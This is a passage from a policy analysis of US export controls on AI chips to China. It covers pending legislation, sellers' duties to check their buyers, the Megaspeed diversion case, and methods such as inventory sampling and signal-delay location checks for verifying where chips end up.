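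### The AI Overwatch Act

The second, more ambitious attempt is the AI Overwatch Act, which Mast introduced in the House and Banks in the Senate. It would write two performance limits into law. A chip above the lower limit would need a licence, and BIS could not license one above the higher limit for China and other countries of concern. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), the bill as introduced would also make Commerce notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then block a licence by joint resolution, as it can with arms sales.

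Mast's committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, objected that the bill would handicap the president in dealing with China, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports. Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted "present", said that "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted the review moved to the start of the application process so that it would not delay production. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, would have preferred a ban on the H200 too.

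Nvidia and AMD lobbied against the bill's provisions in September. They argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chips and deny American companies access to the market, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Events in 2026 weaken that argument for the H200, because Beijing favoured its own chipmakers even when Washington was willing to sell, but they don't entirely refute it. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, so American chips still have a large Chinese market when both governments allow the sales.

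Of the bill's two main parts, the ban would probably matter more. A resolution against a licence would face the same veto as one against an arms sale, and even after the 2026 elections the Democrats will have only 56 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds needed to override it. The notices would still give Congress names and volumes before a sale, whereas Mast published these details at least six months after the approvals. But with around 100 additional applications a year, members would have little time for each one. The ban needs no further vote and would mostly preserve what BIS already does, since Trump says that China should not get Blackwell chips. However, it would stop him or a successor from offering them in a trade deal, an option that Sacks wanted to keep.

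The Senate included the measure in its defence bill in July 2026, but the version the House passed had no comparable provisions. In November the White House added language against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, without endorsing the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill amid Nvidia scrutiny*. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last of the leaders to agree to include the act in the final defence bill.

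Negotiators had not released that text as of 4 December, and accounts differ on how long the ban would last. Meeks said in January that it would keep Blackwell chips from China for at least two years. Lau and colleagues describe the revised version as permanent, and Eastland, whose report is the most recent, says it would last at least 18 months. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for more than half a century, and the president has to sign it.

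## What sellers must find out about their buyers

BIS can review a sale only if the seller applies for a licence, so identifying restricted buyers falls mostly to the seller. A shipment to a Chinese-owned company in Germany looks just like one to a German-owned company there. In March 2026 the Justice Department described companies and their employees as "at the forefront of protecting the national security of the United States". *From Compliance Department to Counterintelligence Function* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls this "an assignment" rather than a compliment.

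### When a seller counts as knowing

A company that ships an H100 to Shanghai without a licence can face a civil penalty even for an honest mistake, because the destination alone triggers the requirement. The headquarters test and the remote-access rule, however, depend on what the seller knows about the buyer's parent company or the data centre's tenants. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains that knowledge also matters for a general ban on proceeding with a transaction when a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

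*3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025), by the consultancy Secretariat, notes that the definition of knowledge covers "reason to know" as well as awareness of a high probability. It also reports that a Senate subcommittee has urged BIS to use the full definition and impose higher fines.

BIS lets sellers rely on what a customer tells them, and repeat it in export documents, until a warning sign, or "red flag", obliges them to inquire. A seller that cannot resolve the matter should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence. Sellers may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods.

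Suppose a reseller in Singapore orders 2,000 accelerators and gives a freight company's warehouse as the final address. That address is a warning sign, and the seller should ask where the chips will run. A data-centre lease in the end customer's name, confirmed by the landlord, might settle the question. If the reseller says only that its customer is confidential, the warning sign remains and the seller should not ship.

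The standard is weaker when nothing looks wrong, because a seller that collects little information will see few warning signs. BIS forbids sellers to block information that would normally reach them, but its guidance is much less clear about how much more they must look for. Companies may therefore not learn how much checking would have been enough until BIS investigates them. The German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million over sensors that reached Huawei, and a BIS official said the company had had several opportunities to avoid the violations.

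### Who is responsible at each stage

| Company | What it can usually see | When it is responsible under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer or server builder | Its direct customer, and some large end customers | It sells to a restricted buyer without a required licence, or knows that a customer will divert the goods |
| Foundry or packager | The designer and the physical chip | It ships a chip that it must presume needs a licence, without one |
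| Distributor | The reseller | It knows that the reseller plans to divert the goods |
| Reseller | The end customer | It sells or re-exports without a required licence |
| Data-centre operator | Its tenants | It moves the chips or changes their use without a required licence |
| Bank or shipping company | Payments or delivery papers | It knowingly helps with a violation |

The ban on helping with a known violation applies to anyone in any country. MassPoint, a law firm, notes that banks generally know less than exporters about the goods, but still cannot rely on a customer's assurances that they have reason to think are false.

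Each resale makes it harder to hold the earlier sellers responsible. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips had come from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. A chain that long may include several honest companies, each holding a signed statement from its buyer, and one reseller that lied. The chip designer can spend the most on checks but often has the least direct contact with the end customer.

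A chip designer keeps some influence after the sale because accelerators need repairs and software support. Knowingly servicing a diverted server is itself a violation. In March 2026, after prosecutors charged people associated with Super Micro over diverted servers, Nvidia said it did not service or support such systems. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren disputed Nvidia's claim that it had not known about the scheme.

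### A check on one buyer

Avellar and Grunewald find that exporters mostly just collect documents covering details such as a buyer's address, date of incorporation and accounts, to confirm that it is not a front company. They propose fuller checks for high-risk buyers. For example, a Malaysian company founded eight months ago might want to buy 10,000 H100s to rent out. At the $25,000 a chip assumed earlier, the order would be worth $250 million.

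**Ownership.** The seller identifies the buyer's directors, main shareholders and every parent company above it, and compares the names with the Entity List and other US government lists. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the headquarters test applies to the ultimate parent too, so the seller has to trace ownership that far. Software can search corporate records quickly, but a service with old or incomplete data will miss a well-hidden owner. The seller should also ask who is lending the buyer money, because a lender with a claim on the whole business may have a good deal of control over it without being a parent company.

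**Line of business.** Official registries and published accounts show whether the buyer does the kind of work it describes. The seller should get these records directly, because a buyer can falsify the copies it supplies. An order for thousands of accelerators would be unusual for a small biology laboratory but not for a neocloud, which rents out as many as it can. This check is therefore least useful for some of the largest buyers.

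The buyer declares in writing what it will run and where, and a neocloud should also name its main tenants. The seller can compare this declaration with the equipment ordered. For example, a company that plans to train a large model needs fast network equipment as well as chips. If the servers are configured in a way that doesn't suit the declared country, that suggests they are going elsewhere.

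**Site and power.** At the 1.4 kilowatts each used earlier, 10,000 H100s need 14 megawatts. If the buyer's lease provides only 5 megawatts, the site can run about 3,600 of them:

5,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW = 3,571

The other 6,400 would have to stay in storage or go somewhere else. There may be an innocent reason, since new data centres often receive power in stages, and in that case the seller could deliver in stages too. Avellar and Grunewald's list of documents includes facility addresses but not power contracts, which would be easy to add and harder to fake if the seller calls the electricity company.

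The seller should compare the size of the order with the buyer's signed contracts. At the hourly rate of $2.50 per chip assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would bring in about $219 million a year if rented all the time. A buyer ordering that many with signed contracts for $20 million a year either expects more demand later or has a customer it has not mentioned, and the seller should find out which before it ships.

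**Repeat checks.** Avellar and Grunewald point out that a check before export cannot serve as continuous monitoring. The buyer may have new owners or tenants a month later. The November 2026 rule requires suppliers who ship without a licence to give a notice, which must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's customer-check guidance. National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether they would notice if a data centre's use changed after delivery. A new order or repair request is a good time to ask again, because the buyer then wants something from the seller.

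### Foundries and the chips that reached Huawei

For a foundry, the buyer is the company that designed the chip, and it may lie about what the chip can do. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American export controls. TSMC suspended shipments to the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after finding that a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's accelerator. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

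CSIS reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these processors. Huawei's later 910C accelerator uses two of them, so that was enough for up to a million accelerators, not counting losses in packaging.

BIS had tried to prevent this kind of deception. Since October 2023, it had treated an order as suspicious if the product contained more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But BIS (2025) found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Some contracts also barred foundries from examining design files, and engineers who could read the files might still struggle to work out a chip's speed.

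The January 2025 rule therefore relies on facts that are easier to verify. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and the packager can help it count the transistors in the finished product. An advanced process triggers the presumption that the chip is of the data-centre class, which the foundry can overcome in three ways:

- The designer is on BIS's approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Sony and MediaTek.
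- The designer is "authorised", which means that it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied and partner countries, has no parent in a restricted country and agrees to let the foundry report on it.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside the restricted countries, or an approved packager does, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS initially approved 24 packagers.

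As BIS first wrote the rule, designers had to apply for approval to keep their authorised status after 13 April 2026, and lost it 180 days after applying. The foundry has to complete a customer-check form for each authorised designer and report to BIS every quarter on the chips it sold to that designer. The form's questions include whether the final destination is a freight company and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" counts as a warning sign.

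Sophgo could not have qualified as approved or authorised because it is Chinese, but it could still have obtained chips if a packager confirmed a low enough transistor count. The November 2026 rule narrowed that option for designers based in, or owned from, China, other listed countries of concern or the five countries newly added to the licence requirement. These designers must now generally be approved or authorised. The rule also requires a licence to send a controlled-class chip anywhere in the world if its designer is neither approved nor authorised.

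The change makes it harder to repeat the Sophgo scheme, but it may also restrict ordinary products. BIS does not let companies headquartered in China onto the approved list. On a strict reading, a foundry making an advanced phone chip for one of these companies might therefore have no way to overcome the presumption and would have to apply for a licence, even though the chip is not an AI accelerator.

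### A data centre's own customers

The remote-access rule creates a similar problem for companies that sell chips to data centres, because these sellers have to know about tenants who are the data centre's customers rather than their own. BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who directly or indirectly owns each tenant.

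If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS treats this as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review. This is slightly weaker than presuming that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can still look for other evidence, such as an independent auditor's report that protects tenants' names. But a supplier that ships without resolving the warning sign would have a poor defence, because BIS can infer knowledge from ignoring it.

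Nvidia has reportedly told cloud providers that at least 51% of their computing services must go to customers outside China. It has also removed half the companies from its list of pre-approved Asian buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The 51% limit resembles BIS's older test of whether a Chinese company is the data centre's primary user, but it does little to ensure that a provider complies with the new rule. A data centre with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 to a Chinese company and meet Nvidia's limit, but the new rule would require a licence from the 758th chip onward.

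### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. It became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status that brings Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed had used its relationship with Alibaba to get this status, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). In 2024, Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral.

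The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding and November 2025, making it the largest buyer in South-East Asia. Megaspeed's size and rapid growth were reasons to ask questions, but not proof of smuggling. The controls then largely did not cover renting to Chinese customers, so demand from those customers could explain very large purchases.

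The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In September a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا* relays a later New York Times report that some Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and that officials worried Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after they left. The officials also suspected, without conclusive proof, that some chips had already gone to China. They passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities.

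In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* adds that BIS agents and Singaporean officials then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the US agencies call its chief executive. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

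Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had no evidence of diversion. In 2026 Jensen Huang called its dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. But on 3 December he told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections and that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list. Huang said that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. That plausibly explains why the chips were in boxes, but not why Megaspeed refused to show them.

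Both statements can be true only if Nvidia later counted the remaining chips. Even a complete count would show where the chips were that day, not whether they had stayed there.

In her opening statement, Warren said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in data centres in Shanghai, and she accused Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, of lying about smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang accepted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. He said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating. Senators also questioned him about an affair with Alice Huang that he had not reported to the board.

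Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in November 2026 that it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and take an inventory of its chips. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into possible violations, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. A separate Singaporean investigation continues, and neither has led to a finding in court.

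On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of diversion, a much lower standard than proof of a crime. Alibaba called Apex's listing "erroneous" and said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, noted that BIS had left out a footnote that normally extends such listings to more foreign-made goods. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports BIS's reply that its other rules already prohibit exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed without a licence, wherever the chip was made.

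Whether Nvidia met its own duty depends largely on the months before June 2025. By then Megaspeed, a new company, was making enormous purchases, a Chinese lender had a claim on much of its business, and American officials had at some point told Nvidia of their suspicions. These warning signs called for an inquiry, and Nvidia says it made one. Public accounts do not establish when officials first contacted Nvidia, when Megaspeed first refused an inspection, or how much equipment Nvidia supplied in between. A prosecutor would need those dates to show that Nvidia kept selling after it knew, or had good reason to know, that something was wrong.

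### Paying for honest checks

A seller loses a sale whenever its checks lead it to reject a buyer. At an assumed gross margin of 70%, turning away a $100 million order costs $70 million in gross profit. Accepting a bad order may cost nothing, and any penalty will probably come years later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned Nvidia's checks in November 2026, asking whether it had known its client and made a "robust effort" to prevent leaks, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

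Companies can reply that they are still the best placed to check. Nvidia knows what a normal order looks like, which data centres are ready for new equipment and when a small buyer suddenly asks for thousands of chips. BIS would need many more staff to learn as much. When chips are scarce, Nvidia also loses little by rejecting a suspicious buyer, because it can sell to another. But scarcity does not ensure that sellers check carefully. Chips were scarce in 2024, and Megaspeed still had preferred access to them.

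Nvidia is now changing who does this work. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes a new chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board, and a new vice president for intelligence and national security. A board committee will oversee security and export controls. The reporting line to the board is probably the most useful change, because it gives the compliance officer a way to object to a sale the chief executive wants. Responsibility had been unclear. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it.

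An internal officer still works for the seller. Aarne and Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes independent auditing firms that BIS would accredit and supervise. Importers of certain goods would have to hire one of these firms, which would be responsible for detecting diversion through site inspections and other methods. The auditors could check far more buyers than BIS's own staff can, and competition would give them a reason to find cheaper ways to do it.

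Auditors could also check the sellers. Under Avellar and Grunewald's version, sellers would have to file a standard report on the ownership, sites and intended use of any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year. BIS software would compare these reports with licences and shipping records, and flag any large buyer that has no report. Without this check, a seller could avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer had crossed the threshold.

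An importer that pays for its own audit will prefer a lenient auditor. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same problem, and the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a solution with the state's environmental regulator. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. BIS could run chip audits in the same way, charging importers a fee but choosing the auditor itself. It would need enough inspectors to repeat some of the visits, and the host countries would have to permit those visits.

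## Checking where chips are after delivery

Anyone auditing a data centre needs a reliable way to tell whether its chips are still there. Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could start using within about a year. The table shows their ratings, which are based on judgement rather than tests.

| Method | What a good result shows | Power to detect violations | What the operator must allow |
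|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | The papers match one another | Low | A look at its records |
| Site inspection | The chips checked were there that day | High | Entry to the building |
| Video inspection | The chips on camera appeared to be there | Medium | Fixed cameras or a guided video tour |
| Returning randomly chosen chips | Those chips were close enough to reach a US office in a day or two | High | Removal of a few chips |
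| Timing a signal | A particular chip was within a certain distance of a server | High | Answers from the chip over a network |

### Papers, visits and cameras

An auditor tracing documents picks some chips and follows them from the factory to the data centre through licences, invoices, customs filings, waybills and warehouse records. The names, quantities and destinations should match at every step. This is cheap because software can do much of the reading. But a smuggler can forge papers, and a foreign reseller may refuse to show its own. The method is therefore most useful for catching American companies that sell directly to a buyer they should have turned away.

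On a site visit, an inspector compares the serial numbers in the racks with a list of the chips that should be there, but BIS often has no such list. Licence applications and export filings record how many chips went to a buyer, not how many the buyer still has, and the general record-keeping rules do not require an inventory. BIS has required inventory logs and half-yearly reports from some data centres that it approved in advance, and it could extend these requirements to others.

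Serial-number stickers are also easy to copy. Prosecutors allege that men associated with Super Micro used dummy servers to deceive inspectors, so Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. A slower but stronger check is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

Site visits take a lot of staff time. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough for the work BIS already has. They would reserve site visits for risky buyers and for cases where another check has found something odd.

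Video is cheaper, and the auditor can either watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries one around the data centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses sealed cameras to monitor nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. The obvious risk now is that AI could generate fake video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that cryptographically sign their footage and placing them in view of one another. The auditor can also ask staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

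In the late 1980s and early 1990s the IAEA concentrated on checking particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Even a flawless inspection of a declared data centre has the same weakness, because it cannot find chips at an undeclared one. It can reveal missing chips only if the inspector knows how many the owner should have.

### How many chips to check

An inspector does not have to look at every chip. Suppose 5% of a large fleet is missing. A randomly chosen serial number then has a 95% chance of belonging to a chip that is still there, and the chance that 59 such numbers all turn up is

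0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. Smaller losses need larger samples:

| Share of the fleet missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the fleet if it is much larger than the sample. Fifty-nine checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. But 5% of 100,000 chips is 5,000, enough for a substantial cluster, so an inspector should take larger samples from larger fleets. The inspector must also select the chips at random and keep the selection secret until the check begins. If the operator chooses which racks to show, the calculation no longer applies.

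A missing chip may simply have broken. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which Avellar and Grunewald cite, found that the centre physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If the inspector's list is a year old, the chance that 59 random numbers include at least one innocently replaced chip is

1 − 0.9955⁵⁹ ≈ 0.23

Almost a quarter of honest operators would therefore fail the test. An up-to-date register of chips would prevent most of these false alarms, because operators would report each replacement as they made it.

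Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a register of every chip's serial number and owner. Inspectors could draw their samples from it. BIS could also notice when two data centres reported the same serial number, and could ask the last recorded owner what had happened if a chip turned up in Shanghai. Making the register complete would be difficult. Nvidia and the server builders could report their own sales, but BIS would also need foreign resellers to report theirs, and some governments may not help BIS make them do so.

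With a register, BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24–48 hours to ship those chips, by an established courier, to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Chips that arrive on time are unlikely to have been in another country when the request was made. Staff would check the chips and send them back, and a late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

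The cost to an honest owner should be modest. If 59 chips were away for two weeks each, the lost rent at $2.50 an hour would be about $50,000, or $400,000 if removing each chip stopped a whole server of eight. By comparison, the 10,000-chip neocloud described earlier would earn about $219 million a year. BIS could also lend replacements from a reserve stock. Newer systems may be more awkward because some have two Nvidia accelerators and a central processor mounted on one board, so the owner would have to send the whole board.

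The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake or relabelled chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Timing a chip's answer

Measuring signal delay allows much more frequent checks without moving any chips. Each advanced accelerator contains its own secret cryptographic key. For each check, a server at a known location sends the chip a new random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The server then uses the signature to confirm which chip answered, and the response time to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server.

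A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to travel both ways:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server within 5 ms, it is within 500 km of that server. A chip about 2,500 km away, roughly the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong, would take at least 25 ms to answer.

A fast answer is much more informative than a slow one. A chip in the next building might take 25 ms to answer because the network is busy or the cable takes a long route. The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign its answer. The server should therefore ask repeatedly and use the fastest answer.

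The check has to be more precise when the nearest border is closer. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 ms, it is within about 500 km. A circle of that radius includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the answer does not identify the country, but it rules out China. The same circle around Hanoi includes the Chinese city of Nanning. A server in Hanoi would need an answer in about 1 ms to rule out China, so it would have to be close to the data centre.

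Brass and Aarne, whose earlier study Avellar and Grunewald cite, estimate that developing the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, would cost less than $1 million. A network of servers would cost another $2.5–12.5 million a year. The upper figure would buy 500 H100s at $25,000 each, so cost is a weak objection to the method.

A more serious problem is that a chip cannot respond until someone has installed it and connected it to a network. The method therefore cannot check chips during shipping or storage, and chips diverted on the way to the data centre never send a first response. It would also have missed Megaspeed's boxed equipment. BIS could narrow the gap by setting a deadline for each chip's first response and arranging a visit if a chip is long overdue. It would still have to allow for construction delays and for data centres that keep their machines off outside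 networks for security.

A determined operator can deceive the method, so BIS should treat a good answer as evidence and still make occasional visits.

Engineers have already made a basic version of location checking work on H100s, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who give no figures for its accuracy. Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

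### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that it announced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. Nvidia at first presented it as an optional tool for finding faulty or underused chips. The data centre installs a small program on its servers, which collects readings such as how busy each chip is and how much memory bandwidth it uses, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. According to TechSpot, the service's dashboard also shows where the chips are.

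On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It said the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery. A hundred thousand chips is less than 2% of the 5.9 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone.

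EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service judges location from server readings and communication delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations in an audit or when the requirement will begin. The same article says the program works on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but provides cryptographic proof of a chip's identity only for the last two. BIS would therefore have to rely more on what the server reports when checking a neocloud that uses H100s and H200s, which are Hopper chips.

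The company under inspection owns the server and can switch the program off. If the program suddenly stopped reporting, Nvidia could treat that as a warning sign and stop supplying the customer, but TechRadar notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. The requirement also leaves out buyers that are not neoclouds, such as a university or a telephone company with its own chips, so a smuggler could presumably pose as one of those.

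### A radio inside the chip package

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio in the same sealed package as the accelerator, so that the operator doesn't control the check. A licensed phone company would run a private mobile network at the data centre, and the chip would send its response over that network instead of through the owner's server.

The main problem is that answers over a mobile network take varying amounts of time, and each millisecond of variation adds about 100 km of uncertainty to the distance. On ordinary 5G, the slowest answers that the verifier would have to accept took about 39 ms longer than the fastest, or about 3,900 km. With a low-delay type of 5G, the difference fell to 2.6 ms, or 260 km, and the system rejected every answer that had travelled an extra 300 km each way.

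These results come from computer simulations of a single chip on an otherwise empty network, whereas a real site might have thousands of chips. Rajaraman and colleagues also have not simulated the check that the radio is communicating with the right base station. Even if the design works, chipmakers would have to build the radio into new chips, and it would not help locate the millions already sold. A firmware update could add timing checks to many of those.

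The design can also stop a chip from working. After each successful check, the chip receives a short-lived permit to keep working, and if the permit runs out, the chip pauses until it passes again. An earlier proposal would have erased the chip's key and permanently disabled the chip after a failed check. The permits are safer for honest owners, whose chips should fail about one check in a thousand by chance. The verifier would flag a chip only after nine failures in a thousand checks, which should happen to an honest owner's chip in about one of every million sets of a thousand checks. Still, an owner whose phone network breaks down would lose the use of its chips.

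### Who is using the chips

A restricted company can use a chip remotely even when the chip is where it should be. BIS or an auditor therefore has to check the data centre's accounts, as well as the chips in its racks, to apply the November 2026 rule on remote access.

Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of rented capacity based on billing records, usage measurements and the logs that show which chips each customer had. For each customer, the provider would calculate

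operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

and report the total twice a year. A company that rented 757 H200s for 30 days and achieved 40% of their peak speed would have performed about 7.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the training run in the first section.

This total measures work, while the November rule limits the computing capacity a tenant has at once. Suppose one tenant uses 2,000 H200s for 10 days and another uses 667 for 30 days. They do almost the same amount of work, but only the first exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP. An auditor enforcing the rule therefore needs to know how many chips a tenant had at once, which a monthly bill may not show.

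The auditor can test whether the records are complete by comparing the chip-hours billed with the chip-hours used, as estimated from electricity consumption. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to sell in a 30-day month. If its invoices account for 4 million but its electricity use suggests that every chip was busy, the auditor should ask who used the other 3.2 million. The operator may have used them itself, or it may have a customer it did not report.

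Most of these records already exist because providers need them to charge customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical mechanisms and classes billing records as ready to use. Because each provider sees only its own customers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. The audits would also depend on earlier customer checks, since a bill made out to a front company does not show who controls the company.

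It is harder to check what a tenant is computing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it on tenants who try to disguise their work. Recognising training would also not be enough to police the exemption for recommender systems, because companies train those too.

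A more ambitious idea is to put a tamper-proof meter on the chip to count its operations. The H100 already has counters that engineers use for debugging, but its firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Until the early 2030s, auditors will probably have to rely on accounts and logs.

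### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. The version introduced in May 2025 would have required exported chips to have, within 180 days, a mechanism for verifying their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a looser version in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to verify, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone has illegally diverted the chips to a destination of concern. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would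 count, as would location checks by signal delay. Commerce would choose between the options.

The committee's version would therefore not guarantee that any chip reports its location. Commerce could comply by ordering only inventories, which would be much less useful for hundreds of thousands of chips in many countries. It could also use signal delay for routine checks and inspections for chips that don't respond.

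Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so an operator might have time to prepare for them. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but nothing in the quoted text prevents Commerce from choosing the dates and serial numbers at random. Rehman also thinks a one-year deadline is too long, but one year is only the maximum, and Nvidia already has a product Commerce could start from.

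Negotiators had not released the final text as of 4 December. Eastland reports that the bill will probably require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so negotiators seem to have kept the choice between the two. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadline, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### Feasibility and back doors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this" (reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report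 Says*, 2026). Foster added that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Two and a half weeks later, Nvidia announced its requirement that neoclouds install a service that tracks chips, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The association's objection is stronger if the law demands proof that works even when the owner is hostile, because Fleet Intelligence depends on the owner's cooperation and hardware that doesn't is still at the simulation stage. The words "to the maximum extent practicable" would let Commerce accept less than proof.

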